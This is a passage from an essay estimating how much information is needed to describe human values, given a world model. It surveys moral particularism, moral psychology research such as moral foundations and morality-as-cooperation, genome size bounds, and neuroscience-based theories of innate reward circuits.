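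But holism is compatible with rules. The rule "Pleasure counts in favour of an act unless it is pleasure in someone's suffering" lets context change whether pleasure counts in favour. Some philosophers build the exception into the reason, so that only non-malicious pleasure counts. Either version needs further work, because a victim may take some satisfaction in seeing her attacker punished, and not everyone would condemn her for it. If we excuse her, the exception needs its own exception, and the rule gets longer. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that a wise person can judge new cases reliably only if such reasons and conditions are finite in number and work in regular ways.

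A cautious particularist can accept rules of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, the strongest defensible version of the view may be that sound moral thinking does not depend on principles, which are at best crutches. That claim is about how people should think, and it sets no minimum length for a description of morality. *Particular Reasons* (Berker 2007) attributes to particularists the bolder claim that no finite statement specifies when a feature gives a reason. In Richard Holton's version, each moral truth is explained by some principle, but no finite set of principles explains them all. If so, a complete code of moral truths would need infinitely many principles.

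Dancy also argued that if holism is true, any moral principles without exceptions would be "cosmic accidents". Generalists, who think morality depends on principles, dispute this. Whoever is right, an accidental regularity shortens a description as much as a necessary one.

### Learning from finitely many cases

In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue that moral verdicts must follow a pattern. They describe how a judgment changes as we learn more facts. We hear that someone broke a promise and think she acted wrongly. Then we learn that she did it to save a life, and decide that she acted rightly. When we learn that many more people died as a result, we return to our first verdict.

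In this example the verdict changes only when the description does. Philosophers of nearly every school accept supervenience, the more general principle that two acts cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. A complete list could therefore pair every possible description of an act with its verdict. This alone doesn't help generalists much, because the list might be endless and the right acts on it might have nothing in common except being right.

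The argument therefore depends on a further step about how people learn the word "right". Nobody learns it by going through the complete list of right acts. People hear others use it in a limited number of cases and then apply it to new ones, often in the same way as people who learned it from different cases. If right acts had nothing in common that a learner could pick up, the old cases would give her no guidance about the new ones, and she would be guessing. People clearly aren't guessing, so right acts must share some pattern that a finite mind can recognise.

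The learner need not be able to state this pattern. People can see at once that a sentence is ungrammatical without knowing which rule it breaks, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this comparison to show that perceptive judgment is compatible with underlying rules. McDowell's virtuous person might see what to do in each case and still be following a pattern she has never put into words.

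McDowell had already considered how little teaching people get. A pupil sees what to do in a few instances, hears some talk about why, and can then tell what to do in new cases. He calls this remarkable, but thinks a hidden formula would make it harder to explain, because the pupil would have to guess the formula from the same few instances. He suggests instead that teaching makes people sensitive to new kinds of similarity, given the human nature and way of life they already share. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks learners must extract a formula, but a weaker one to Jackson, Pettit and Smith, since a similarity that people can learn to recognise is already a pattern of some kind.

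Philosophers still dispute whether someone outside the moral outlook could see the pattern. Particularists who say no call morality "shapeless", meaning that right acts share nothing that could be described in non-moral terms. McNaughton and Rawling, in *Naturalism and Normativity*, compare moral reasons to tin openers, which are all physical objects although physics gives no reason to group them. A physicist who had never heard of tins might see nothing in common between a blade on a handle and an electric machine with a toothed wheel. Tsu, in *Shapelessness and predication*, defends shapelessness against a related argument by Jackson, Pettit and Smith, that a word must apply to things because of how they are. He does not claim to have proved that morality is shapeless.

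The physicist would understand the grouping, however, once someone explained what tins are and why people want to open them. An outsider to morality would need to know much more, perhaps including the inherited tendencies and upbringing that make some similarities stand out to people. This could be a lot of information, but it is finite, because people with finite brains acquire a moral outlook within a lifetime.

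The argument from learning applies to the judgments people actually make, and it doesn't guarantee that what they have learned covers every possible act. Two people who were taught the same things might disagree about the first strange case they meet, just as Wittgenstein's pupil continued the series differently from everyone else after 1000. Holton could also be right that no finite set of principles explains every moral truth. Some moral truths might then not be covered by anything people have learned, and those would take up no room in anyone's brain.

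A person's moral judgments can therefore be impossible to codify in words and still take a finite number of bits to specify. The size of her whole brain sets only a very loose upper limit on that number. A tighter limit would count only the inherited information and experience that affect her moral judgments. Ten thousand yes-or-no corrections could supply at most 10,000 bits to a child who already understood the situations. The explanations and stories that come with them could supply many more, and we can't infer from the argument how much the child had to inherit to learn from them.

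## How moral psychologists have counted and organised values

A child's moral education is hard to measure in bits, but psychologists can study its results by asking adults what they value and which acts they condemn. Research programmes that do this have reached different counts. Kurt Gray finds a single theme in all moral judgment, Oliver Curry finds seven kinds of morality, and Shalom Schwartz divides human values in general into nineteen. They disagree partly because they count different things. Schwartz counts groups of questionnaire answers, Curry counts social problems that morality solves, and Gray counts the mental templates people use to judge an act.

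### One circle, ten slices or nineteen

Schwartz, a social psychologist, studied values in general, not only moral ones. His questionnaire asks people how important each of several dozen values is as a guiding principle in their lives, and his 1992 study used student samples from 20 countries. He mapped the answers, placing two values close together if people who rated one highly tended to rate the other highly. The values formed a rough circle, which he divided into ten broad values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Neighbouring values, such as tradition and conformity, are easy to pursue together, while values on opposite sides, such as power and universalism, tend to conflict.

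The circle does not have to be divided into ten values. In 2012 Schwartz and his colleagues divided it into nineteen, for example by separating independence of thought from independence of action. He also groups the values into four broad regions (openness to change, self-enhancement, conservation and self-transcendence), and a position on a flat map takes only two coordinates. The same pattern of answers can be described with nineteen values, ten values, four regions or two coordinates, so here too the count depends on the grouping.

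The circle is also a poor guide to morality in particular, since few people think they have a duty to seek stimulation. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, complain that existing questionnaires typically ask whether people have a trait, not whether they think it is morally good, and that most respondents are university students or people with internet access.

### How factor analysis produces a count

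Moral foundations theory is the best-known attempt to list specifically moral concerns. It began in 2004, when Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph reviewed work in evolutionary psychology, cultural psychology and anthropology, and proposed five "foundations" on which cultures build their moralities, usually called care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Jesse Graham and colleagues later wrote a 30-question survey to measure these foundations, and used factor analysis to test whether the answers fell into five groups.

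Factor analysis starts from the correlations between answers. If people who agree strongly with one statement about compassion also tend to agree strongly with five others, a single hidden quantity, or factor, might explain all six. The model treats a person's answer to question i as

xᵢ = aᵢ₁F₁ + aᵢ₂F₂ + … + aᵢₖFₖ + eᵢ

where F₁ to Fₖ are the person's scores on k factors, each a is a "loading" that measures how strongly the answer depends on that factor, and e is whatever the factors leave unexplained. A computer can find the loadings that best reproduce the correlations for any given k. The researcher has to choose k, either by a statistical rule or from a theory. More factors always fit the data at least as well, and with enough of them the model fits perfectly but no longer summarises anything.

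Graham and colleagues found that five factors fitted better than one or two. In later studies, though, the fit was usually well below the conventional standard, and researchers in the United Kingdom thought two factors, compassion and traditionalism, might explain the answers there. Two large cross-country comparisons of a 20-question version of the questionnaire reached opposite conclusions. Doğruyol and colleagues (2019), in *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable across WEIRD and non-WEIRD cultures*, found support for at least five moral factors in 30 societies, although the loadings differed between WEIRD societies (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) and the others. Iurino and Saucier, using data from 27 countries, concluded that the questions worked too differently across countries for the scores to be compared.

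Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023), in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, responded by rewriting the questionnaire and changing the theory. They split fairness into equality (people should be treated the same and end up with the same) and proportionality (rewards should match contributions), which made six foundations. They wrote 116 statements and cut them to 50 over three rounds of testing, with 3,360 participants from the United States, India, Iran, Ecuador and China. They then tested the 50 on 3,902 people in 19 other countries and kept the 36 that worked best, six for each foundation.

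The split has good support. Equality and proportionality scores had an average correlation of only 0.21 across the 19 countries, ranging from about zero in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates. Someone who wants everyone to have the same income may or may not want hard workers to earn more, and a single fairness score would hide that difference between people.

The total of six is less secure, because Atari and colleagues fixed it in advance. They also removed 14 statements that loaded on more than one factor, which makes the remaining groups look more distinct than the original pool of moral opinions. Even so, some of the remaining statements fit their factor poorly. "Caring for people who have suffered is an important virtue" has a loading of 0.73 on care and almost none on any other factor, but the statement that the body is a temple housing something sacred loads more on authority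 (0.37) than on purity (0.21), the factor it is supposed to measure. Purity also failed the test for comparing averages between countries, because nearly 40 per cent of its baseline parameters differed from country to country and the accepted maximum is 25 per cent.

The researchers also tested which of the six scores cluster together, and found one cluster in 16 of the 19 countries and two in Ireland, New Zealand and Peru. The same data could therefore be evidence for six moral concerns or for one general tendency to care about morality. The single cluster may also be partly due to some people agreeing with most statements in a questionnaire, since agreeing with any of the 36 statements raises a score.

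### What six scores leave out

Factors, like any measure of how people differ, miss the values that everyone shares. The average care score was above the midpoint of the scale in all 19 countries, from 3.03 out of 5 in Japan to 4.38 in Egypt, but this widespread approval of compassion adds nothing to the count of factors. Atari and colleagues also marked statements for possible removal if too many people chose the highest or lowest answer. This makes sense when the aim is to tell people apart, but it can remove shared values before the analysis starts.

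The scores also lack the information needed to judge a new case. Each foundation score is the average of six answers from 1 to 5, so it can take 25 different values, and six such scores hold at most 28 bits. The 36 answers could hold about 84. If a nurse scores 4 on both care and authority, we still can't tell whether she thinks a colleague should disobey a doctor who orders a painful and probably useless treatment, since she cares about both suffering and obedience. To predict her verdict, we would need to know how she understands the situation and how she weighs the two concerns in cases like this one, which the scores don't record.

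The scores are limited even in how well they predict other questionnaires. In a further sample of 1,410 people, most of them American, the new foundations explained an average of 37 per cent of the variation in 30 measures such as empathy, religiosity and support for redistribution, compared with 30 per cent for the old ones. The new questionnaire also overlaps heavily with Schwartz's. People who valued tradition, obedience and social order, which appear as one region on his map, tended to score high on three of Haidt's foundations: authority (a correlation of 0.76), loyalty (0.71) and purity (0.68).

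### Seven ways of cooperating

Curry and his colleagues object that the list of foundations is ad hoc, and they take theirs from game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is another's loss. In a non-zero-sum game, both can gain, or at least avoid a loss. Two animals that want the same food, for instance, can fight until one is badly hurt, or they can display their strength and let the weaker one back down. The loser goes hungry either way, but neither gets injured. Curry and colleagues think that human morality is a collection of solutions to problems like this, and they pair seven types of cooperation with seven kinds of morality:

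- helping relatives (family values)
- working together for mutual benefit (group loyalty)
- exchanging favours (reciprocity)
- displaying strength in a contest (bravery)
- giving way in a contest (respect)
- dividing a disputed resource (fairness)
- recognising who had something first (property rights)

This list does not include purity, or care as a separate item. They consider care too general a term because it covers kindness to relatives, friends and strangers, which evolved for different reasons.

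To test the theory, Curry and colleagues searched anthropologists' accounts of 60 societies, chosen to represent the main regions of the world. They collected 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources and recorded whether each described any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. They found 962 such judgments, and 961 were positive. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who according to one account admired open theft because it showed that the thief feared no one. In seven other paragraphs, the Chuuk approved of respect for property.

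The result of 961 out of 962 is weaker than it sounds, because coders counted the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval. The evidence for fairness was also thin. It appeared as a moral good in only nine societies, compared with 54 for respect for property, and an independent coder at first agreed poorly with the authors about which paragraphs concerned fairness, because the coder included ordinary sharing. Still, the coders never disagreed about whether a paragraph was positive or negative, and a society that condemned bravery or helping one's family would probably have stood out. The survey is good evidence that these seven things are widely approved of, but it does little to show that the list is complete.

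Several commentators, whose replies appeared with the article, argued that its account was incomplete. The psychologist Paul Bloom pointed out that people everywhere care about sex and the treatment of the dead. He wrote that people who are outraged at a man who has sex with a pig are hardly upset that he is a bad cooperator. The philosopher David Wong added personal autonomy and the beauty of a well-performed ritual, as in Confucian ethics, to the list of omissions. Curry and colleagues answered that rules about corpses may protect public health and that much of sexual morality may turn out to serve cooperation, but they accepted that nobody has shown this yet.

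If the theory were complete, morality might seem very simple. Its authors write that every moral judgment rests on one question, whether a behaviour promotes cooperation, even when two kinds of cooperation conflict. On this view, a whistle-blower who disobeys her boss is right because reporting the crime serves a larger form of cooperation. Given a world model that could work out the effects of every act, K(V | W) might be little more than the length of that question.

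But like the earlier argument about Deep Blue, this confuses the function of morality with its content. Bloom noted that the theory does not describe how people arrive at their judgments. Two other commentators, Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, gave cases where people clearly don't ask the question. Many condemn the sale of kidneys, even though buyer and seller would both benefit, because they think the human body is sacred. A description of these people's values has to include the sacredness of the body, whatever purpose moral rules originally served.

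The list of seven behaviours also doesn't rank them. Curry and colleagues had the impression that family came before the group in some societies and after it in others, though their method couldn't measure this. A strict ranking would add only about 12 bits of information, since seven items can be ordered in 5,040 ways. However, a fixed ranking would be a poor model of how people decide, because someone who puts family first may still refuse to help her brother hide a murder. People who share a value, such as fairness, can also disagree about what it requires. In an experiment that Smith and Kurzban describe, one player did three times as much work as the other to earn a sum of money. That player thought it fairer to divide the money in proportion to the work, while the other thought equal shares were fairer.

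### Whether every wrong is a harm

Gray and his colleagues think that all these lists have harm in common. Schein and Gray (2017) argue in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality* that people judge an act by comparing it with a mental template of harm, in which one mind intentionally causes damage to another. The closer the act seems to this template, the more immoral it seems. Haidt, by contrast, has argued that people often condemn an act first and look for harm afterwards to justify themselves.

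The obvious difficulty for this view is that people condemn acts that seem to hurt nobody. The first moral foundations questionnaire included the statement that people should not do disgusting things "even if no one is harmed", and many people agree with it. Gray answers that they perceive harm anyway. In his book *Outraged*, quoted in Deseret News (2025), he calls feelings of harm "the master key of morality" and says that they explain why people condemn supposedly harmless wrongs. A religious person, for example, may think that a private sexual act damages the soul of whoever does it, harms the community or offends God. *Morality in Our Mind and Across Cultures and Politics* (Gray and Pratt, 2024) argues that the elements of harm (intention, causation and suffering) are universal, while culture affects where people see them. If so, one kind of moral mind could produce many different values.

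Put this way, the theory risks becoming impossible to refute, because a researcher could claim that people see harm in anything they condemn. To avoid this, researchers have to measure perceived harm separately from moral judgments and show that it predicts them.

Womick, Kubin and colleagues (2026), in *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims*, come closer to doing so. In twelve studies they examined people's assumptions about who is especially vulnerable to harm and mistreatment, sorting possible victims into the environment, the "othered", the powerful and the divine. These assumptions predicted moral judgments, implicit attitudes and charitable behaviour, and usually explained the link between politics and moral judgment better than moral foundations did. On this account, liberals and conservatives both care about victims but disagree about who they are.

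That result supports the harm theory but doesn't settle the matter. Some of the advantage could come from asking more specific questions, since a person's view of how easily the environment is damaged is more closely related to her view of pollution than her general compassion is. Cause and effect could also run the other way, with someone who already condemns blasphemy coming to think of God as someone who can be wronged.

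On the pluralist side, Atari and colleagues say monists have never made clear why humans should have only one morality, apart from a preference for simple theories. They also compared how strongly each foundation was connected to the other five. Authority had the strongest connections in 14 of the 19 countries, and care had them in none. If concern about harm lay behind all the other foundations, one might expect care to have the strongest connections. Gray could reply that the care questions measure compassion for people who suffer, which is narrower than perceived harm. A person can see sacrilege as very harmful without being particularly compassionate.

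Curry and colleagues raise a different objection. They point out that hitting a stranger is wrong but hitting an attacker in self-defence is not, and that many people approve of punishment that hurts. They conclude that cooperation explains when harm is wrong. Gray might reply that people don't see the attacker as a victim. Each side can explain the other's examples in its own terms, so the choice between them depends on which better predicts new cases.

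The complexity of human values depends only partly on whether Gray is right. His template is short, but applying it requires knowing what counts as damage, who can suffer it and how much blame an intention deserves. People who use the same template still disagree about abortion, flag burning and killing animals. Some of that disagreement is about facts, which belong to the world model, but some is about whose suffering matters and how much, which adds to K(V | W) whatever we call it.

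### Rules that nobody taught

The research programmes described so far sort moral concerns into kinds. John Mikhail, a legal scholar and philosopher, tried instead to write down the rules that produce moral judgements. He modelled his account, universal moral grammar, on Noam Chomsky's theory that children are born with knowledge of the general form of human languages.

His main evidence comes from trolley problems, a family of thought experiments that began with Philippa Foot. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, a bystander can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In another, she can stop it only by pushing a large man off a bridge into its path. Either action kills one person and saves five. Most people accept turning the trolley but reject pushing the man, and they often can't explain why.

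Mikhail proposes that people unconsciously break an act down into its causes, aims and side effects, much as a listener breaks a sentence down into its grammatical parts. They then apply rules that resemble those of criminal law. One rule prohibits battery, which is touching or striking people without their consent. Pushing the man is battery, and the bystander uses it as a means to save the five. When the death is on the side track, she foresees it but does not need it for her plan. Each of these rules fits in a sentence or two. Analysing the situation is most of the task, and a good world model could do that without having any morals.

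Mikhail then makes a moral version of Chomsky's argument from the poverty of the stimulus, arguing that children couldn't learn such rules from what they hear. Parents tell them not to hit, but hardly anyone explains the difference between a means and a side effect, and most adults couldn't state it. Because people make the distinction anyway, he infers that much of the grammar must be innate.

Shaun Nichols, a philosopher who also runs experiments, replies in *Rational Rules* (2021) that children can learn a lot from little evidence through ordinary statistical learning. A child can learn from the examples she hears and also from the absence of examples she would have expected. Suppose she is trying to work out whether a rule prohibits only dropping litter or also leaving other people's litter on the ground. Every example of someone being scolded for dropping litter fits both rules. But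 under the broader rule, she should sometimes hear somebody scolded for walking past a crisp packet, so if she never does, the narrower rule is more likely.

This reasoning, which psychologists call the size principle, has a simple mathematical form. If a rule h covers |h| equally common kinds of violation, the probability of hearing a particular series of n examples is

P(examples | h) = (1/|h|)ⁿ

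as long as the rule covers all of them, and zero otherwise. To take made-up numbers, let the narrow rule cover ten kinds of violation and the broad rule twenty. After one example that fits both, the narrow rule is twice as well supported. After five it is 2⁵, or 32, times as well supported, so a child who began with no preference should be about 97 per cent confident in it. Each example has supplied one bit of evidence, and no adult has ever mentioned the distinction between doing and allowing.

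The same distinction applies when people refuse to kill one person to save five. A rule against killing prohibits an action, whereas a rule to minimise deaths would also make it wrong to stand by. If children mostly hear objections to what people do, they have good reason to learn rules of the first kind. Mikhail's argument is therefore weaker than it looks, because it assumes that learners need explicit instruction or counterexamples.

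Nichols's reply has a limit too. The child in the example compares two rules that she can already formulate, so she must already be able to tell doing from allowing. The calculation also assumes that adults scold children for a representative sample of violations. If adults notice when a child drops litter more often than when she leaves litter on the ground, she will become confident for a bad reason. Statistical learning can explain how she chooses among possible rules, but not where those possible rules come from. Bloom notes that even the youngest babies psychologists can test object to physical attacks, which suggests that some preferences come very early, but objecting to hitting is much simpler than distinguishing a means from a side effect.

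### Values of different kinds

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller has a more basic objection to lists of values. He thinks they mix reflexes, emotions, conscious preferences, social norms and taboos, which work through different psychological mechanisms. He mainly criticises the use of expected utility theory, which represents everything a person wants on one scale, to describe human psychology. On that scale, a liking for one flavour of jelly bean differs from a Muslim's refusal to eat pork only in degree.

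He imagines a working mother who tells a household AI what she likes, including chocolate croissants, blue silk dresses, promotions at work, the safety of her baby and going to Mass on Sundays. If the AI has only her ratings of how much she likes each one, it will predict her choices badly. She will probably give up a croissant to save money, but she may refuse to consider any price for her baby's safety. Her religion may help predict what she eats, but her taste in architecture does little to predict her taste in music. Values also differ in how early in life they settle, how strongly genes influence them, and how often people claim to hold them when they don't.

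Even if the taboo had a very large number on the single scale, enough jelly beans should outweigh it for a man who never tires of them, as with the doughnuts and the novel. Putting taboos in a separate class that always comes before ordinary preferences would avoid this, but doing so would concede Miller's point. How wrong people judge an act to be can also differ from how willing they are to do it. Smith and Kurzban report that people say they are more willing to kill one sibling to save five siblings than to kill one stranger to save five strangers, yet they consider the two acts equally wrong. A single number for each act could not represent both the judgment and the willingness.

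Values of many kinds may still have a short description. If there were eight kinds, labelling each value with its kind would take three bits. The label could save more bits than it uses, because anyone who knows that a value is a religious taboo can guess that the person who holds it won't trade it away and probably learned it from her parents. Miller himself argues that sorting values into types helps a learner to generalise, and a classification that does this usually shortens the description too.

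In *The psychology of ultimate values*, Rigoli (2021) suggests that values form a hierarchy. At the bottom are experiences that are naturally appealing or unpleasant, such as food, pain and social approval. Above them are things people learn to value because they lead to those experiences in a particular setting. At the top are "ultimate values", general goals that have tended to lead to rewarding experiences across many settings. Rigoli illustrates this with Alexander the Great choosing between conquest, philosophy and luxury. In his invented figures, a life of conquest gives Alexander a 90 per cent chance of a rewarding experience on the battlefield, 40 per cent in the palace and 90 per cent in the public square. If he spends equal time in each, his average chance is 73 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for either alternative. So he chooses conquest, and from then on he pursues it for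 its own sake, even in the palace, where luxury would be more rewarding.

This is a theory with a worked example rather than an experimental result, but it shows why a list of values can be long or short depending on what one counts. Alexander has a single ultimate value, seven possible courses of action that serve one goal or another, and an innate set of rewards that he shares with nearly everyone. On Rigoli's account, someone who knew those rewards and Alexander's whole history could work out the rest.

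## What the genome specifies and what learning adds

In Rigoli's account, a person's values develop from innate rewards and life history. The information that specifies the innate rewards has to fit in a fertilised egg, mostly in its DNA, which limits its size. Several writers on AI alignment have concluded from that limit that the generators of human values must be fairly simple. A description of the values themselves could still be much longer, because experience adds information too.

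### How much a genome can hold

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities and takes 2 bits to record, so the whole sequence takes 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. Much of the sequence probably does nothing. Comparisons with other mammals suggest that natural selection preserves only about 8.2 per cent of it, which comes to about 508 million bits, or 64 megabytes. *Is your brain more complicated than your fridge?* (2022) assumes that at most 10 to 15 per cent matters, which gives 75 to 115 megabytes.

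Some estimates are lower. One writer on LessWrong argued that the brain's core learning algorithms must fit into 25 megabytes, or 100 million bases, because a species can maintain only a limited number of useful bases. Selection preserves useful DNA by removing individuals who carry harmful copying errors in it. Another estimate is 7.5 megabytes for the code that wires a brain with 100 trillion synapses. That is exactly one per cent of the 750 megabytes often quoted for the genome, so it looks more like a rule of thumb than a measurement.

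One reader thought even 7.5 megabytes was far too much for morality, because other primates already have the basic genes and humans needed only a few more mutations. That may be true, but counting only those mutations measures something different. A list of them is a conditional description, which is short because it assumes we already have a description of a primate.

Others object that people are too quick to call DNA junk, since much of it switches genes on and off without coding for protein. A commenter on *Evolution could encode the brain in DNA* speculated that some of this non-coding DNA contains most of the information about the brain, though he called the idea a crackpot theory. The objection is fair against estimates that count only genes, but it applies less to the 64-megabyte figure, which includes every sequence that selection seems to preserve, coding or not.

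A more basic objection is that DNA isn't a blueprint. In a discussion of *Mechanisms too simple for humans to design*, one participant compared it to the seed of a computer-generated world. The seed may be a short number, but an elaborate algorithm turns it into mountains and rivers, just as protein folding and cell growth turn DNA into a brain. Somebody replied that such an algorithm doesn't remove the need to specify a useful design. If a particular arrangement of objects in Minecraft takes 100 bits to specify, one would have to search through roughly 2¹⁰⁰ seeds to find a world that happens to contain it.

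The reply is right about anything that evolution had to select. Chemistry can add any amount of detail to a brain, but it didn't evolve to make people loyal or kind, so the information that specifies those tendencies has to come from the genome or from experience. The objection does show that a few bits of DNA can have large effects. As another comment on evolution and the brain pointed out, a genome can copy and recombine parts of a brain that already works, much as a few lines in a high-level programming language can use a large library.

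Most of these figures are upper limits for the whole body, and even the 7.5 megabytes covers the wiring of the whole brain, not just values. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, tried to narrow the estimate by leaving out the genes for "mere biology". He estimated that the remaining generators of values were no more complex than tens or hundreds of rough face detectors. If such a detector took 10,000 bits, a hundred of them would take a million bits, or 125 kilobytes.

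Leaving out the rest of the body is risky, though. A commenter on his talk pointed out that thyroid disorders affect mood, and through mood the values that people express. People might also have different values if their skin felt no pain, or if adolescence lasted two days instead of several years. So genes unrelated to the brain can be among the generators. This makes Wentworth's much lower figure less certain, but doesn't affect the 64-megabyte ceiling, which includes the genes for the thyroid.

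### A learner and its teacher

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has the most detailed proposal for what the innate machinery does. His *Two subsystems*, last revised in January 2026, divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain by volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Its learning rules and rough layout are innate, but its billions or trillions of adjustable connections start out random, so at first it produces nothing useful. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains rules that evolution has fixed.

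Byrnes compares these rules to what programmers call business logic, such as the lines in tax software that attach an extra form for companies in California. One rule produces goosebumps when a person is cold. Another makes her hungry when she is short of food, rewards her cortex for finding food, and reduces her fertility. Such rules can't be derived from any elegant principle, so the genome has to specify them more or less one by one.

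The steering subsystem also trains the learning subsystem. Human and squirrel cortices run roughly similar learning algorithms, but the human brainstem might reward gaining status, while the squirrel's might reward burying nuts. Byrnes thinks the drives behind love, guilt, loyalty and a sense of justice are innate in this way. Part of his evidence is his impression that some high-functioning sociopaths he has known understood the world and themselves but lacked some of the usual social instincts. A few acquaintances are thin evidence, but if he is right about them, a good world model doesn't supply moral values by itself, and K(V | W) includes some information about those instincts.

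*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* also mentions Byrnes's view that the steering subsystem would take thousands of lines of pseudocode, an informal outline of a program. At eight bits per character, 5,000 lines of sixty characters each would take 2.4 million bits, or 300 kilobytes, which is less than one two-hundredth of the 64 megabytes. Real brain circuits might need far more detail than an outline gives, but a much longer program would still fit.

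### Thousands of kinds of cell

If the steering subsystem consists of many separate rules, we might expect it to need many kinds of parts. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, claims to find this pattern in recent atlases of the mouse brain. Researchers make such an atlas by measuring which genes are active in each of millions of cells and grouping cells with similar activity into types.

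The cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons, but the atlases show the greatest variety of neurons in deep areas such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. Different parts of the cortex mostly have the same types in slightly different proportions. In the preprint's terms, larger learning regions have many more neurons but hardly any more types, whereas in steering regions the number of types rises quickly with the number of neurons. This pattern would also help explain how the human cortex could grow to twice the size of a chimpanzee's in six million years, since such growth needs more copies of existing parts and little new genetic information.

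The preprint describes the steering subsystem as a complex innate reward function. In rodents, researchers can produce thirst, itch, nausea or something like loneliness by stimulating particular groups of cells. Electrical stimulation of steering regions in human patients has led to despair, shame and, in some cases, extreme generosity. The human cases are more relevant to morality, but they show only that these regions can set off a moral emotion. A patient who feels ashamed after stimulation of the hypothalamus may still depend on her cortex for her idea of what is shameful.

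The cell types are weaker evidence for a long reward function than they first appear. The same regions control breathing, sleep and body temperature. Swallowing alone requires them to activate dozens of muscles in the right order, at a moment when the animal isn't breathing in. Many of the types may exist for such tasks and have no effect on what the animal wants. A count of cell types also doesn't give a number of bits, because it leaves out how the cells connect and what makes them fire. The atlases are independent data, but the preprint's interpretation of them is not independent support for Byrnes's theory, because the preprint credits him with inspiring the idea of the two subsystems.

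The descriptions "complex reward function" and "simple generators" can be compatible, because people who use them are often making different comparisons. Three hundred kilobytes of rules would be complex compared with AlphaZero's reward, which is plus one for a win and minus one for a loss, but simple compared with everything a person learns in a lifetime.

### From tickling to jokes

The steering subsystem has no concepts of debt, popularity or professional respect, yet people care about all three. Asterisk magazine gives the example of a researcher who feels ashamed after making a mistake in front of a scientist she admires. Her shame comes largely from innate circuits, but no innate circuit could contain a description of an admired scientist.

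Byrnes proposes that the learning subsystem contains circuits he calls thought assessors, probably in and around the striatum. Each one learns to predict a particular signal from the steering subsystem. His best-developed example is laughter, which may have evolved as a signal of play. An innate circuit triggers laughter when a young animal detects a little danger, such as a playmate's paw, but no sign of serious trouble. At first, the laughter assessor receives input from many neurons in the learning subsystem and predicts poorly. Connections from neurons that help predict laughter grow stronger, and the others weaken. A baby laughs at tickling and peekaboo, but as the assessor learns to use more abstract patterns, the child begins to laugh at social awkwardness and eventually at jokes.

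With this arrangement, the genome only has to provide the original trigger, the assessor and the connection between them. It doesn't need to specify any concept the child will later find funny. Asterisk reports that Byrnes expects hundreds or thousands of assessors, including one that predicts how rewarding a thought is overall.

Some evidence from songbirds supports part of this theory. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Certain dopamine neurons respond to whether each note comes closer to the memorised version or moves further from it. This error signal is suppressed when the bird sings to a mate. The reward therefore depends on a particular learned song, which the bird's genome could not contain. Fruit flies have about twenty kinds of dopamine neuron that send different signals to different parts of a learning centre, so an animal can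 have several teaching signals at once. Neither finding shows that thought assessors produce human shame, and Asterisk calls the theory far from validated in its details.

### Why the genome can't point at death

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, has argued that it is nearly impossible for the genome to control learned concepts directly. He begins with the example of programmers who want an AI to value trees. They expect the AI to develop a concept of trees, but before training they can't know where in the network the concept will be or how the network will represent it. So they can't write a program in advance that finds the concept and rewards the AI for having more trees.

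Turner argues that the genome faces the same obstacle. A brain learns the concept of death during life, and the genome can't specify in advance which neurons will represent it, so it can't encode a circuit that detects thoughts of death and makes them frightening. He says the same about thoughts of one's family, cheating on a partner, or being scammed. But the genome can attach reactions to sensory input, because nerve fibres from the eye or the skin arrive at predictable places. It could, for example, specify an innate detector for cute faces connected to the retina.

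Turner doubts that the genome could find a concept by its usual location in the brain. He argues that people who are blind from birth develop very different functional areas, so their concept of a person is probably somewhere else. If caring about others depended on a circuit that checked the usual location, people born blind should lack that concern. His personal estimate of the chance that evolution had found some other way to detect thoughts about people was first under 4 per cent, then about 8 per cent and later 3 per cent.

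Several commenters thought he had overlooked what an indirect method can achieve. A newly hatched chick will follow a large object that moves near it, usually its mother but occasionally a person or a glider. It needs only an innate detector for large moving objects to start following, and it then learns to recognise one particular hen. People may avoid incest in a similar way. They seldom feel attracted to those they grew up with, whether or not they are related, while siblings who grew up apart can feel attracted. The innate rule seems to depend on childhood familiarity rather than kinship.

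Turner answered that imprinting relies on things the chick can see, which his argument allows. He saw no equally simple cue for being cheated, for instance, that would explain why people care so reliably about punishing cheats. One comment on *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals* suggests that an instinct to look at faces would fill a child's experience with social information, and that a general learning algorithm might then develop a detector for cheating without any gene for it. Brains can similarly develop neurons that represent Spider-Man, even though evolution did not provide for them.

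Another critic pointed to signals from inside the body. Animals had circuits for hunger, fear and mating long before the cortex evolved, and the cortex learns partly by predicting what those circuits will do. A person who thinks about a stranger with a weapon can feel her body react, so the learned concept is already connected to the older circuits. Turner asked how anyone knew that this gave the genome access to abstract concepts. The two sides disagree partly about what "access" means, since both agree that genes influence concepts through intermediaries. In both accounts, people learn the concepts with the help of fairly simple cues from the genome.

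We easily overestimate what is innate, because traits that everyone around us shares may still come from a shared environment. In the 1960s, anthropologists and psychologists showed people in many societies the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal. American students saw the lines as equal only when one was about a fifth longer, while San foragers in the Kalahari hardly experienced the illusion. One explanation is that the students grew up among buildings with square corners. If experience can influence sight this much, we can't assume that a common moral reaction is innate just because it feels immediate.

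### Two accounts of learned values

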